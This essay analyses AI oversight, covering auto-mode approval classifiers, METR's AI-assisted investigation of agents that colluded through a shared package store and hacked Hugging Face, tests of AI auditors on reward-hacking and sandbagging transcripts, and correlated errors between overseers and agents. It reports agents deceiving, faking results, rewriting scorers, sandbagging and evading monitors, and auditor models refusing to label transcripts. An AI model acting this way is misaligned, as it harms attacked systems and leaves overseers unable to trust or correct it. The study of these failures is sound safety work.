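In the bottom row, harm rises even if the agent does no more work than before. The flagged sessions suggest a smaller margin than the tester study does. Among them, serious unrequested harm was 2.6 times as common in manual sessions as in auto mode ones, so the two modes would cause equal amounts of it if auto mode had 2.6 times as many flagged sessions as manual mode.

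Among customers on Team and Enterprise plans, auto mode users complete about 25% more sets of code changes, so the published figures do not show that auto mode has increased work eightfold. The number of commands has probably grown by more than 25%, since an agent may run hundreds of them for one set of changes. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes a user whose agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three sets of changes. If the agent had needed approval every few minutes, it would have stopped soon after the user went to bed.

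Over a longer period, the total number of harmful actions that get through could rise because agents are working more hours. Inside Anthropic, agents' working hours first overtook people's in March 2026 and were six times as many by August, according to a company study of its own staff reported by Inc. Russia. If people's hours held steady, agents' hours rose about sixfold in five months. That is most of the way to the break-even point in the tester study, and past it if the classifier misses 17%. Auto mode doesn't explain the whole rise, since much of it must come from better models and new uses. Better models may also attempt fewer dangerous commands per hour. But agents at Anthropic spent 80% of session time waiting for a person to reply, so unattended work could grow a lot more. A company that adopts auto mode should therefore track the number of harmful actions that get through each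 month as well as the classifier's miss rate, because the number can rise even when the rate holds steady.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its individual and Team plans. Its published test data cover only Claude Code. Office workers are less able than programmers to judge a technical command, so the classifier may outperform them by a wider margin than it outperforms programmers. But their agents also take different actions, such as sending messages and changing shared documents, often without the version history that programmers can fall back on. The miss rates for code are weak evidence of how well the classifier judges these actions.

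Claude Duet, a personal agent that Anthropic launched the same month, combines AI review with human approval. Inc. Russia reports that it uses the same classifier as Claude Code but still shows the user every message, payment, signature and deletion and waits for consent. It won't trade securities or move money between accounts even with the user's approval. An ordinary person can understand a request to send a message or make a payment, so human approval has a better chance of working here than it did for programmers approving commands. But if users have to approve 40 messages a day, they may soon do so without reading them, as programmers did with commands.

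## METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack: AI analysts examining AI agents

Auto mode's classifier judges one action at a time. After a serious incident, someone also has to work out what many agents did over several days, and why. In August 2026, outside investigators gave most of that work to AI models and described the models' mistakes in unusual detail.

In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret code. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages. They soon worked out how to generate the secret codes, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify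 them for cheating. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They broke into its servers on 11 July, and Hugging Face shut them out two days later. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

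### Three people, six days

OpenAI let three people examine its records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. Greenblatt did most of the transcript analysis. The three spent six days in OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI limited them to seven questions and to events up to 13 July, and it could remove non-public information from their report. OpenAI did not pay METR, but it supplied the AI analysis free of charge.

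By the third visit, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. Albergotti (2026) estimated in *Humans can't fight AI with AI* that the transcripts alone contained as much text as 10,000 novels, or nearly eight novels each. If three people each read a novel a day, they would finish about two transcripts in six days and need nine years to read them all.

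The investigators therefore delegated the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with records. In each search, Sol went through every transcript in pieces, listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another Sol agent, acting as an analyst, read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others. It could send sub-agents to read whole transcripts, and it wrote up its conclusions for the investigators.

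This work used about $400,000 of credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI had launched at least 20,000 agents, and examining that many as closely would cost about $6 million.

The investigators mostly saw what the AI analysts had selected for them. If the search, a sub-agent's summary and the final write-up each preserved 90% of the important facts, only 73% would reach the investigators. They couldn't tell from the write-up which facts were missing.

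### Why a thousand pages were hard to check

The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages. METR found many of the write-ups hard to understand, and the write-ups often did not highlight the most important findings. For three of the 12 searches, the investigators had too little time to make much use of the final analysis.

The original records were no easier to read, because the agents wrote in abbreviations and code words. For example, they used "poisoned" for an agent that had already seen its secret code and so expected the scorer to disqualify it. To check a summary of one message, an investigator had to read much of the surrounding transcript, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. Wijk told The New York Times, in an article that The Indian Express republished, that the code words often confused the AI analysts too.

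Sloan (2026), in *Slop-vestigation and the digital pantograph*, points out another drawback of delegating. People who read documents themselves come away with new questions, whereas a model told to answer questions about them returns only answers. The investigation gives this some support. Greenblatt writes that the team learned several central facts only on the third visit, including the role of one agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments to others. But much of the delay occurred because OpenAI didn't supply most of the transcripts until then. The investigators also asked an agent to look for anything interesting, without a set question. Many of its claims didn't hold up, but it did find real conflicts between agents.

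### Errors that went unnoticed

METR gives three reasons to be cautious about its findings. The AI analysts may have made errors that nobody caught, they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they examined, and the investigators had no reliable protection against an analyst that deceived them.

Some of the AI analysts' errors were discovered. One analyst missed a large amount of data in an early version of a chart, and the investigators didn't realise this for some time. Another analyst invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An investigator can catch an invented difference by comparing the two sets. Missing data is harder to notice because the chart looks complete without it, so the investigator needs to know in advance roughly how much data the chart should contain.

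Other results depended heavily on how the investigators worded the question. A search with a narrow definition found that at least 20% of the agents wanted to tamper with their transcripts. Earlier searches found about 50%, but they used looser criteria that also counted some other ways of cheating the scorer.

Searches for rare behaviour often produce false alarms, and this happened in METR's investigation. When GPT-5.6 Sol searched for agents that had considered alerting a human, it returned ten cases, of which only three to six were genuine. People can easily check ten cases, but not the thousands that a larger search might return.

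Agents had also faked commands or results in about 7% of the transcripts, and the analysts' first search for deception missed the fakes.

### Analysts that took the agents' side

The clearest example of credulity concerns an agent that used stolen login details to propose a malicious change to private code at Hugging Face. The agent labelled the change as temporary network diagnostics. The AI analyst that described this episode didn't make clear that the agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive.

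The investigators then had another AI analyst review the episode. It concluded that the earlier analyst might have been too harsh. It argued that the agent had received approval from "the board" and that, for all the agent knew, the code's owner might have approved too. The board was the message board where the agents were planning their attack. Albergotti compares this reasoning to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because the other robbers had approved the job.

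The reviewer looked for permission and found that other agents had given it, but didn't check whether they had any right to. Auto mode's classifier made a similar mistake when it treated a user's vague request as consent to something drastic. The reviewer's second opinion moved the verdict further from the truth. Both AI analysts gave weight to the attackers' approval. Checking for the owner's approval in a record that the agent couldn't write to would have shown whether the action was authorized.

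METR saw no sign that either analyst meant to mislead anyone. Wijk told The New York Times that the main problem with the AI analysis was that it was "very credulous", and that the agents' reasoning often swayed it.

The investigators couldn't correct for this by rejecting every innocent explanation. One agent considered loading some code in a way that would look "less suspicious", which sounds like an attempt to fool a person. An AI analyst argued that the agent was only trying to get past a filter that rejected malicious-looking web addresses. The analyst's explanation may well be right, since agents in the incident often reasoned about evading automatic checks.

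Credulity is more damaging than carelessness because it biases the results in one direction. A careless analyst sometimes overstates an agent's guilt and sometimes understates it, so its errors partly cancel out over 1,300 transcripts, but a credulous one usually understates the guilt, and reading more transcripts only makes its wrong answer look better supported. METR worries that its account may be too charitable about the agents' reasoning and deception, and may also exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated they were.

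This weakens one of the investigation's more reassuring findings, that agents rarely tried to hide what they were doing from people. The finding relies on an AI analyst's summary and the examples it chose to show. It has some support from OpenAI, whose researchers had the same impression and whose monitors had found nothing notable up to that point, but OpenAI had an interest in the answer.

### No protection against a lying analyst

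GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack and cooperated with other agents in work it knew was forbidden. METR worried that reading hundreds of transcripts in which agents helped one another might encourage an AI analyst to side with them. The investigators noticed no lies, but they were not confident that they would have detected them.

The team's failure to find a lie is weak evidence that there was none. They took some time to notice the missing chart data although nobody was trying to hide it, and an analyst that wanted to conceal something could have left it out in the same way. The better argument that the analysts did not lie concerns their motives. Greenblatt writes that the team had no strong reason to expect intentional sabotage from these models, though he doubts that future investigators will be able to assume the same.

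### Checks that did not rest on the analysts' word

The investigation's most dependable results came from tasks in which the investigators could confirm an answer without trusting the AI that gave it.

The most useful check was a random sample of 100 messages from the board, which the investigators took on their second visit, when they had about 285 transcripts. They tried to find the agent that had written each message. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. Either way, most of the messages about the attack came from agents whose transcripts the investigators didn't have. OpenAI then sampled 2,000 messages. About 300 were clearly about the attack, and it could trace only a quarter of them.

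OpenAI responded by inviting the investigators back and giving them nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. The investigators had found out how much was missing from the original 285 by comparing them with the message board, a separate record of the same events, using a sample of 100. More careful analysis of the 285 transcripts alone could not have shown this.

On the third visit, the investigators repeated the check with 100 messages and the larger set:

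| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely author, but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

An AI analyst also did this search, but its answers were easy to verify. When it reports where an agent wrote a message, an investigator can open the transcript there and check whether the message matches. A missed match would make the records look less complete than they are, so careless searching wouldn't create false confidence in their completeness.

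METR concluded that agents in its set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board. One message in the sample of 100 was untraced, so the best estimate is 99%. However, the true share of messages from other agents could be as high as about 4.7%, at 95% confidence, so METR's wording is slightly stronger than the sample alone can support. The share of messages traceable to exact actions could be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. Many of the gaps in tracing arose when an agent's virtual workspace reset and erased its recent history, or when a transcript broke off early.

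The sample covers only the main message board, but agents also communicated elsewhere. The sample also can't show whether the AI analysts understood what they read, since an analyst can be given a complete transcript and still accept a false excuse.

The investigators also had to reconstruct when each action happened, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. Agents sometimes saw the real time, for instance after asking the computer for the date. The investigators used those moments as fixed points and estimated the times between them by counting steps. To test this method, they hid known times one by one and predicted each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 predictions, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes of the real time.

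That test overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster, which makes them easy to predict. The worst prediction was about nine hours off. So the investigators asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions, ten fixed points and ten estimates. The fixed points were correct to within seconds and the estimates to within a few minutes. This check was independent of the AI analysts, but small. If a quarter of all estimates were badly wrong, a sample of ten would still contain no bad ones about 6% of the time.

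The investigation's main findings therefore deserve different amounts of trust:

| Finding | How the investigators reached it | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the main message board | A fixed text search for the board's address | Anyone with the records can repeat the search, and the sample found almost no other authors |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript | METR gives no error rate for this search |
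| Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it | AI analysts labelled the agents' motives | The investigators had no time to inspect the labels carefully |
| Agents rarely tried to hide from people | An AI analyst summarised the results of a search | OpenAI's researchers had the same impression |

Greenblatt adds that the team checked its most important claims by hand as well as it could, and asked the AI analysts to present their evidence clearly enough for a person to judge. This approach catches invented claims better than omissions, because the investigators could check only what an analyst reported.

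### Was it wrong to use a model from the incident?

Mother Jones pointed out that the investigators relied heavily on one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. Albergotti went further, arguing that using AI to defend against rogue AI had just been tested in the real world and "came up short".

METR replies that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. The amount of text supports this, but the reply only justifies using some AI model, not GPT-5.6 Sol in particular. METR doesn't say whether it could have used another company's model.

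OpenAI would hardly have wanted to send the transcripts to a competitor, because they contained its research secrets. A model with downloadable weights could have avoided that problem by running on OpenAI's own computers, though it might have been less capable. The investigators could have given it only 65 transcripts, or 5% of the total, and looked closely wherever its verdicts differed from GPT-5.6 Sol's. That would have made collusion less of a worry, but it might have done less about credulity, since models from different companies can share the same weakness.

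OpenAI also chose how much time the team had. With a few more months, the three people could have checked many more of the AI analysts' claims, though they still couldn't have read all the transcripts. Cotra told The New York Times that the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, which suggests they were still learning quickly when they stopped.

Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, told the Times that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened. He thought the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was. Using a different analyst would not have widened the investigation's scope.

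The AI analysts were good at finding things in a huge archive, but much less good at judging what those things meant. Greenblatt thinks the team mapped the overall story and got a pretty good understanding of how the agents reasoned about some important topics. Without AI, the team would have had little beyond the message board and a few excerpts. Albergotti's verdict is therefore too harsh if it means that the analysts were useless.

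### Compared with a careful human researcher

METR believes that a reasonable human researcher, with similar instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of the AI analysts' errors and written more useful reports, with confidence that better matched the evidence. The investigators improved the results somewhat by rewriting their instructions to the AI, but the problems remained. These are the judgements of three people who had worked closely with the analysts. They didn't take measurements, which would have required transcripts that people had already labelled.

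METR's comparison favored humans, whereas in Anthropic's test of auto mode the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did. The two results are compatible because the human baselines are so different. Anthropic's testers were answering one approval request after another, while METR had in mind a researcher with as much time as the job needed. No researcher has that much time for 1,300 transcripts, but a company can still come close to that standard by having people study a few transcripts in depth and using their conclusions to correct the AI's.

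METR had found a similar weakness before the incident. In May 2026, it published its *Frontier Risk Report*, a study of the AI agents that four leading companies used internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the results. When progress was easy to verify, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of an adversary.

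The investigation fits that division closely. Finding the author of a message takes a long search, but the answer is easy to check. Deciding whether an agent's label for its code is honest requires considering why the agent might lie, which the AI analysts often failed to do. The May study came out before GPT-5.6 Sol's public release, so the newer model evidently still had the weakness.

Greenblatt doesn't expect better models to solve the problem by themselves. He argues that the difficulty of understanding incidents is growing faster than AI's ability to help. He bases this on one investigation, but the reason he gives is plausible: the improvements that make AI a better analyst also let agents run larger and more complicated projects.

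### Raising an alarm is easier than explaining an attack

An automated overseer might still have caught the attack while it was happening, despite the investigators' difficulties. The investigators had to combine the actions of hundreds of agents over several days to explain the attack, but an overseer needs to recognise only one plainly forbidden action by one agent, such as the use of stolen login details, to raise an alarm.

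OpenAI later ran Auto-review, the system that stands in for users of its coding agent, on records from the incident. Greg Otto of CyberScoop reports that, according to the company, Auto-review would have flagged a "multitude" of dangerous actions. That is encouraging, but the statement includes neither a miss rate nor a false-alarm rate. Flagging many actions in records already known to contain an attack is also much easier than finding such actions in ordinary traffic.

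An alarm is also useful only if people respond to it properly. On 4 July, agents overloaded the shared package store until it failed, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused some of its tests, replaced the store with a clean copy, and approved a restart on 7 July. By the next day, agents were exchanging messages through the new store. OpenAI has since conceded that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

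A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model. METR reports that the researcher disabled or fooled the company's live monitors with modest effort. But if the monitors had also had access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the plan almost immediately.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face left this kind of evidence because they wrote out their reasoning in ordinary language. One reacted to the discovery of the message board with "OH MY GOD!", and others noted that the attack was outside their task before joining it. Greenblatt warns that future agents may do most or all of their reasoning in internal activity that nobody can read as text.

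## Testing AI auditors on transcripts labelled by people

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had no transcripts labelled by people to measure their AI analysts' errors against, but METR (2025) had published a collection of such transcripts from other agents ten months earlier, called MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts). In October 2026, prompted by the investigation, Andy Hall and Dan Thompson used MALT to test newer models as auditors (overseers that examine finished transcripts).

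MALT focuses on two ways an agent can spoil a test of its abilities. Reward hacking is cheating on a task's scoring instead of doing the task. Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability, for example to seem less dangerous.

### How METR built the collection

MALT contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks.

| Type of transcript | Number | Reviewed by people? |
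|---|---|---|
| Natural reward hacking | 103 | Yes |
| Other natural oddities, such as giving up early (some transcripts count twice) | 81 | Yes |
| Staged sandbagging | 1,505 | Yes |
| Harmless | 1,014 | Yes |
| Presumed harmless | 8,229 | No |

METR found the natural cases by looking for suspicious scores, searching for words such as "hack" and "cheating", and having AI models pick out candidates. People then reviewed every case of reward hacking before including it. METR found no severe sandbagging this way, so it staged some examples.

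METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks, refuse them, solve them only in part or imitate a weaker model, without revealing this in its code or answers. The agent often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, which would have made the auditor's job trivial. METR therefore had another model edit the reasoning, for example changing "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task". It put the natural transcripts through the same editor so that the auditor couldn't identify the staged ones by signs of editing.

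### What the auditors caught

METR's AI auditors read each transcript in pieces and gave a score from 0 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). Lowering the score needed to raise an alarm catches more misbehaviour but produces more false alarms. METR judged that its staff could cope with a 5% false-alarm rate during an evaluation. At that rate, its best auditors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. OpenAI's GPT-5 was the best overall.

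In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) kept METR's instructions to the auditors almost unchanged. They retested GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano, and added GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. According to Mother Jones, Hall does research at Anthropic, which gives him a stake in the results.

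Every auditor caught OpenAI's o3 cheating in one case, where it had been asked to build a system for solving programming problems. The agent rewrote the scoring function so that every answer passed, and explained in its reasoning why the official scorer would accept the result.

Auditors can also miss cheating that is just as blatant. In METR's tests, an agent told to make a program run faster instead slowed down the clock the scorer used. A comment in the agent's code described the trick. The auditor, o4-mini, gave the transcript a score of 0 and wrote that nobody had tampered with the timing. A simple search for code that changes the clock would have caught this, which supports Willison's argument for ordinary tools.

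Auditors became much more capable in a year but barely improved at detecting sandbagging, possibly because the evidence is sometimes missing. When METR hid the agents' reasoning, its auditors detected reward hacking about as well, since it leaves traces in the code, but were clearly worse at detecting sandbagging. A deliberately weak answer can look exactly like an honest attempt by a weaker model, and if nothing else in the transcript shows the intent, even a more capable auditor can't tell the two apart.

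Hall and Thompson added a second dataset of risky things that agents had done for users in ordinary work. This dataset is more relevant to companies, because their customers rarely ask agents to take tests. Overall, they found that auditors detect many kinds of misbehaviour fairly well, but that catching more of it means sorting through more false alarms.

### Auditors that refuse the job

Hall and Thompson also tried two newer Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to label the transcripts, so the results don't cover them. The researchers suspected that different wording would have avoided the refusals, but they left the instructions unchanged to keep the comparison with METR's study fair.

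An auditor that refuses to judge a transcript has failed at its job, even if it would have judged it correctly. If a model refuses every transcript, the problem is obvious and the company can use another model. Occasional refusals are more dangerous, because the transcripts that trigger a model's safeguards are likely to be the ones that most need auditing.

This seems to have happened after the UK AI Security Institute's security tests in July 2026. According to *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, Claude Mythos planned how to trick the maintainer of a real software project into accepting malicious code. The AI meant to summarise Mythos' reasoning apparently refused, citing the text's descriptions of social engineering and account compromise. That refusal was quite informative as an alarm, but it would have been useless in a system that recorded it as "no summary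 available" and took no further action.

Suppose an auditor is given 10,000 transcripts, of which 400 contain misbehaviour. It refuses to assess 10% of those 400 and 1% of the harmless ones. On the rest, it catches 80% of misbehaviour with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the company treats refusals as harmless, the auditor catches 288 cases instead of the 320 it would catch if it refused none. If people read the 136 refused transcripts, they will find 40 more cases. About 29% of refusals contain misbehaviour, compared with 38% of alarms, so refusals belong in the same review queue as alarms.

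*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers found Fable 5 refused some prompts or passed them to the less capable Opus 4.8. In an audit, these handoffs could leave the weaker model to judge the worst transcripts, and the error rates measured for one model wouldn't apply to the other's verdicts.

A company can keep a second auditor with different safeguards in reserve. *The Agents are Escaping* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, to defend itself, apparently because a closed American model's guardrails had interfered. The second auditor needs its own tests, since a model that doesn't refuse the work may still do it badly.

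### Counting misbehaviour without catching every case

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case of misbehaviour, but are extremely useful for estimating how common it is. An auditor that misjudges some transcripts can still estimate the total well if its error rates are known, because the expected errors can be subtracted.

An auditor's alarms come from two sources: misbehaviour it detects and harmless transcripts it wrongly flags. The flagged share is therefore

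true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate,

where the detection rate is 1 minus the miss rate. Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

If an auditor flags 80% of the transcripts it should flag and 5% of those it shouldn't, and it flags 8% of all transcripts, then the share that should be flagged is (8 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 4%. Epidemiologists make the same correction when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is.

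In 10,000 transcripts, those figures mean 800 alarms, of which 480 are false, and 80 missed cases. The company knows fairly well that about 400 agents misbehaved, but it doesn't know which ones. That is enough to decide whether a new model behaves better than the last one, but it wouldn't help the company find a missed agent that had left a back door in a bank's software.

The estimate is also only as good as the error rates that go into it. Even if METR's 1,014 reviewed harmless transcripts were a perfect random sample of harmless work, chance alone would leave the auditor's false-alarm rate uncertain by about 1.3 percentage points either way. With 8% of transcripts flagged, the estimated true rate varies as follows:

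| False-alarm rate | 70% detection | 80% detection | 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 6.5% | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| 5.0% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| 6.3% | 2.7% | 2.3% | 2.0% |

The false-alarm rate matters much more here than the detection rate, because misbehaviour is rare and most alarms come from harmless transcripts. If the true false-alarm rate were 8%, every flagged transcript could be a false alarm and the estimate would be zero.

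This is a serious limitation when agents rarely cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports on a test by the security startup Gray Swan, in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time and GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%. The auditor in the example would flag about 8.1% of transcripts from an agent that cheats as often as Fable 5.2, and 5.6% from one that cheats as often as Astra. Because the false-alarm rate is uncertain, the 5.6% figure is compatible with a true cheating rate anywhere from zero to about 2.5%.

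A stricter threshold makes it easier to estimate how common rare misbehaviour is, even though the auditor misses more cases. Suppose that raising the threshold cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.5% and detection to 50%. The uncertainty that the false-alarm rate adds to the estimate then falls by about half. The best threshold for counting cases is therefore different from the best one for catching them. METR found that auditors rarely gave scores between 0 and 10, which leaves few thresholds to choose from, so the best one for counting may not be available.

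Comparing two agents is safer than estimating one agent's true rate, because the comparison doesn't require knowing the auditor's exact false-alarm rate. Suppose the auditor's detection rate is 75 points higher than its false-alarm rate. If it flags 8% of one agent's transcripts and 11% of another's, the second agent's true rate is 4 points higher (3 / 0.75). This works only if the auditor's error rates are the same for both agents.

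### What labelled transcripts cannot show

The test treats the human labels as correct, so it can't show that an auditor is better than the people who wrote them. If an auditor spots cheating that the labellers missed, the test counts it as a false alarm. METR estimates that 6% of the labels in the unreviewed part of MALT are wrong. If every wrong label were a case of missed misbehaviour, a perfect auditor would appear to have a false-alarm rate of about 6% on those transcripts. METR avoided this problem by reporting results only for the reviewed transcripts.

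Labels also depend on definitions. METR counts attempts at misbehaviour, whether or not they succeed, and acknowledges that what counts as an attempt can be open to interpretation. *RH-Detect* (2026), a later benchmark, took 167 "hacking" transcripts from MALT. METR counted only 103 natural cases of reward hacking, so *RH-Detect* presumably uses a broader definition. It also took 167 honest transcripts, and with such an even split, a much larger share of an auditor's alarms will be correct than where misbehaviour is rare.

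AI labelling is cheaper than human labelling but introduces errors. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) used an AI judge whose labels had an F1 score of 0.784 against human labels. An auditor tested on such labels could be marked wrong for a correct answer, or marked right for making the same mistake as the judge.

The way METR found its cases probably makes the auditors look better than they are. It used keyword searches, which find agents that write about hacking, and AI classifiers, which find cases they can recognise. Cheating that neither method detected is either missing from the collection or among the transcripts presumed harmless. The training data of some newer auditors may also include part of the answers, because much of MALT has been public since October 2025.

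Another weakness is that all the staged sandbagging came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whereas 988 of the 1,014 reviewed harmless transcripts came from the newer Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. If an auditor finds an older model's clumsier work more suspicious in general, it will appear better at detecting sandbagging than it is. METR found that telling the auditor which model produced the transcript made no difference, but that doesn't rule out the problem. MALT also contains 1,801 presumed harmless transcripts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would make a fairer comparison once people had reviewed them.

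METR warns that the staged cases are often obvious and that real sandbagging could be impossible to detect from a transcript. Auditors' lower scores on a harder test support this warning. The scores are AUROCs, which measure the chance that an auditor rates a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour as more suspicious than a randomly chosen case of honest work. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On MALT, METR's best auditors reached 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. When Redwood Research asked auditors to tell sabotaged machine-learning research from honest work, the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached only 0.77, even though it could run experiments. The two tests used different auditors and tasks, so the subtlety of the sabotage may not explain the whole gap.

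Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the contest more realistic by having one team of people train the models and another audit them. The first team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. The auditors could read the models' output, examine their internal activity and retrain them, but still couldn't reliably tell which were sandbagging.

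People can catch some of what an automated auditor misses. Anthropic tested its pre-release checks on three models built to commit sabotage, and its automated auditor exposed only one. A person caught the other two by reading some of the transcripts that the auditor had scored as most concerning. The auditor's ranking was therefore more useful than its verdicts, which fits Naagarajan and Streif's advice to rank suspicious runs.

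Even accurate error rates go out of date. MALT's agents are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may write differently, cheat in other ways or hide their cheating better. METR had a model make the agents' reasoning vaguer, shorter, more rambling or a mixture of languages to see whether this would make its auditors less accurate, and it made little difference. But the agents' actions stayed the same, so the test doesn't cover agents that conceal what they do.

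Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at Oxford and the non-profit SaferAI that identifies the same risk inside AI companies. When a company switches to a new model, the monitor keeps judging it by the old model's behaviour until someone updates the rules.

The correction formula can then overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour. Suppose a new agent misbehaves in 4% of its transcripts, like the old one, but its unfamiliar style raises the auditor's false-alarm rate from 5% to 8%. A company that still uses the old rates will estimate that misbehaviour has nearly doubled, to 7.8%. Suppose instead that the new agent misbehaves twice as often as the old one but hides it so well that the auditor's detection rate falls from 80% to 40%. The company will estimate a rate of 3.7% and conclude that the new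 agent is slightly better than the old one. To avoid these errors, the company would need people to label a fresh set of transcripts from each new agent, including a random selection of those that the auditor passed as harmless.

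## When the overseer shares the agent's errors

An overseer can also do worse on an agent that shares its blind spots. If both learned from the same faulty tutorials that a certain command is harmless, the agent will run it and the overseer will approve it. This is a common-cause failure, like the one at CrowdStrike, where the engineers and the validator relied on the same wrong number. Such failures are why aviation requires a monitor to be independent of the system it watches.

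### What a shared cause costs

Take again the agent that goes wrong once in 10,000 actions and the overseer that misses 10% of harmful actions in tests. If their errors are independent, the overseer misses 10 harmful actions in every million actions the agent takes. Now suppose that half of the agent's errors have a cause that also makes the overseer miss them. Of the 100 harmful actions in every million, the overseer misses the 50 that have this cause and 5 of the other 50. Its miss rate for this agent is 55%, and harm is 5.5 times as common as the test suggested.

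For a single overseer, the earlier formula for a chain of overseers gives a miss rate of *s* + (1 − *s*)*m*, where *s* is now the share of the agent's errors that have such a cause.

| Share of errors with a shared cause | Miss rate if *m* is 10% | Miss rate if *m* is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 6% |
| 20% | 28% | 21% |
| 50% | 55% | 50.5% |

If none of the agent's errors share a cause with the overseer's, reducing the overseer's miss rate from 10% to 1% prevents nine tenths of the remaining harm. If half of them do, the same improvement on the other half prevents only 8% of it. Reducing the fraction with a shared cause from a half to a fifth would prevent far more harm, even if the overseer still missed 10% of the other errors.

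### How often models make the same mistakes

Most of the evidence comes from exams, because they have an answer key. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the smaller leaderboard, where every question had three wrong answers, they matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On the larger one, where most questions had nine wrong answers, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

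Shared errors matter when an overseer checks an agent's work by solving the problem itself. It misses the agent's error only if it reaches the same wrong answer, because a different wrong answer still produces a disagreement. Suppose the overseer fails on half the questions that the agent got wrong. It would miss 17% of the agent's errors if its wrong answers matched the agent's only by chance, about a third of the time, but 30% if they matched 60% of the time.

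When Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others, the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. The graders marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given the same answer.

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so a fair measure of similarity has to allow for that. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed one called CAPA:

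similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that two models give the same answer, based on the probabilities they assign to each option. Expected agreement is the same figure for two unrelated models with the same accuracies. Suppose two models each score 80% on questions with four options. If they were unrelated, they would both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong answer 1.3% of the time, so expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree 80% of the time, they exceed expected agreement by 14.7 points out of a possible 34.7, which gives a similarity of 0.42. A similarity of zero would mean they are no more alike than their accuracy implies.

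Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 problems, without an answer key. The more a model resembled the grader, the higher its marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because models that resembled a good grader tended to be good themselves. With accuracy controlled for, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the grader. One large Qwen model passed 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate.

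The researchers also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of the difference. If that trend continues, overseers will become less independent of the agents they check while people come to rely on them more.

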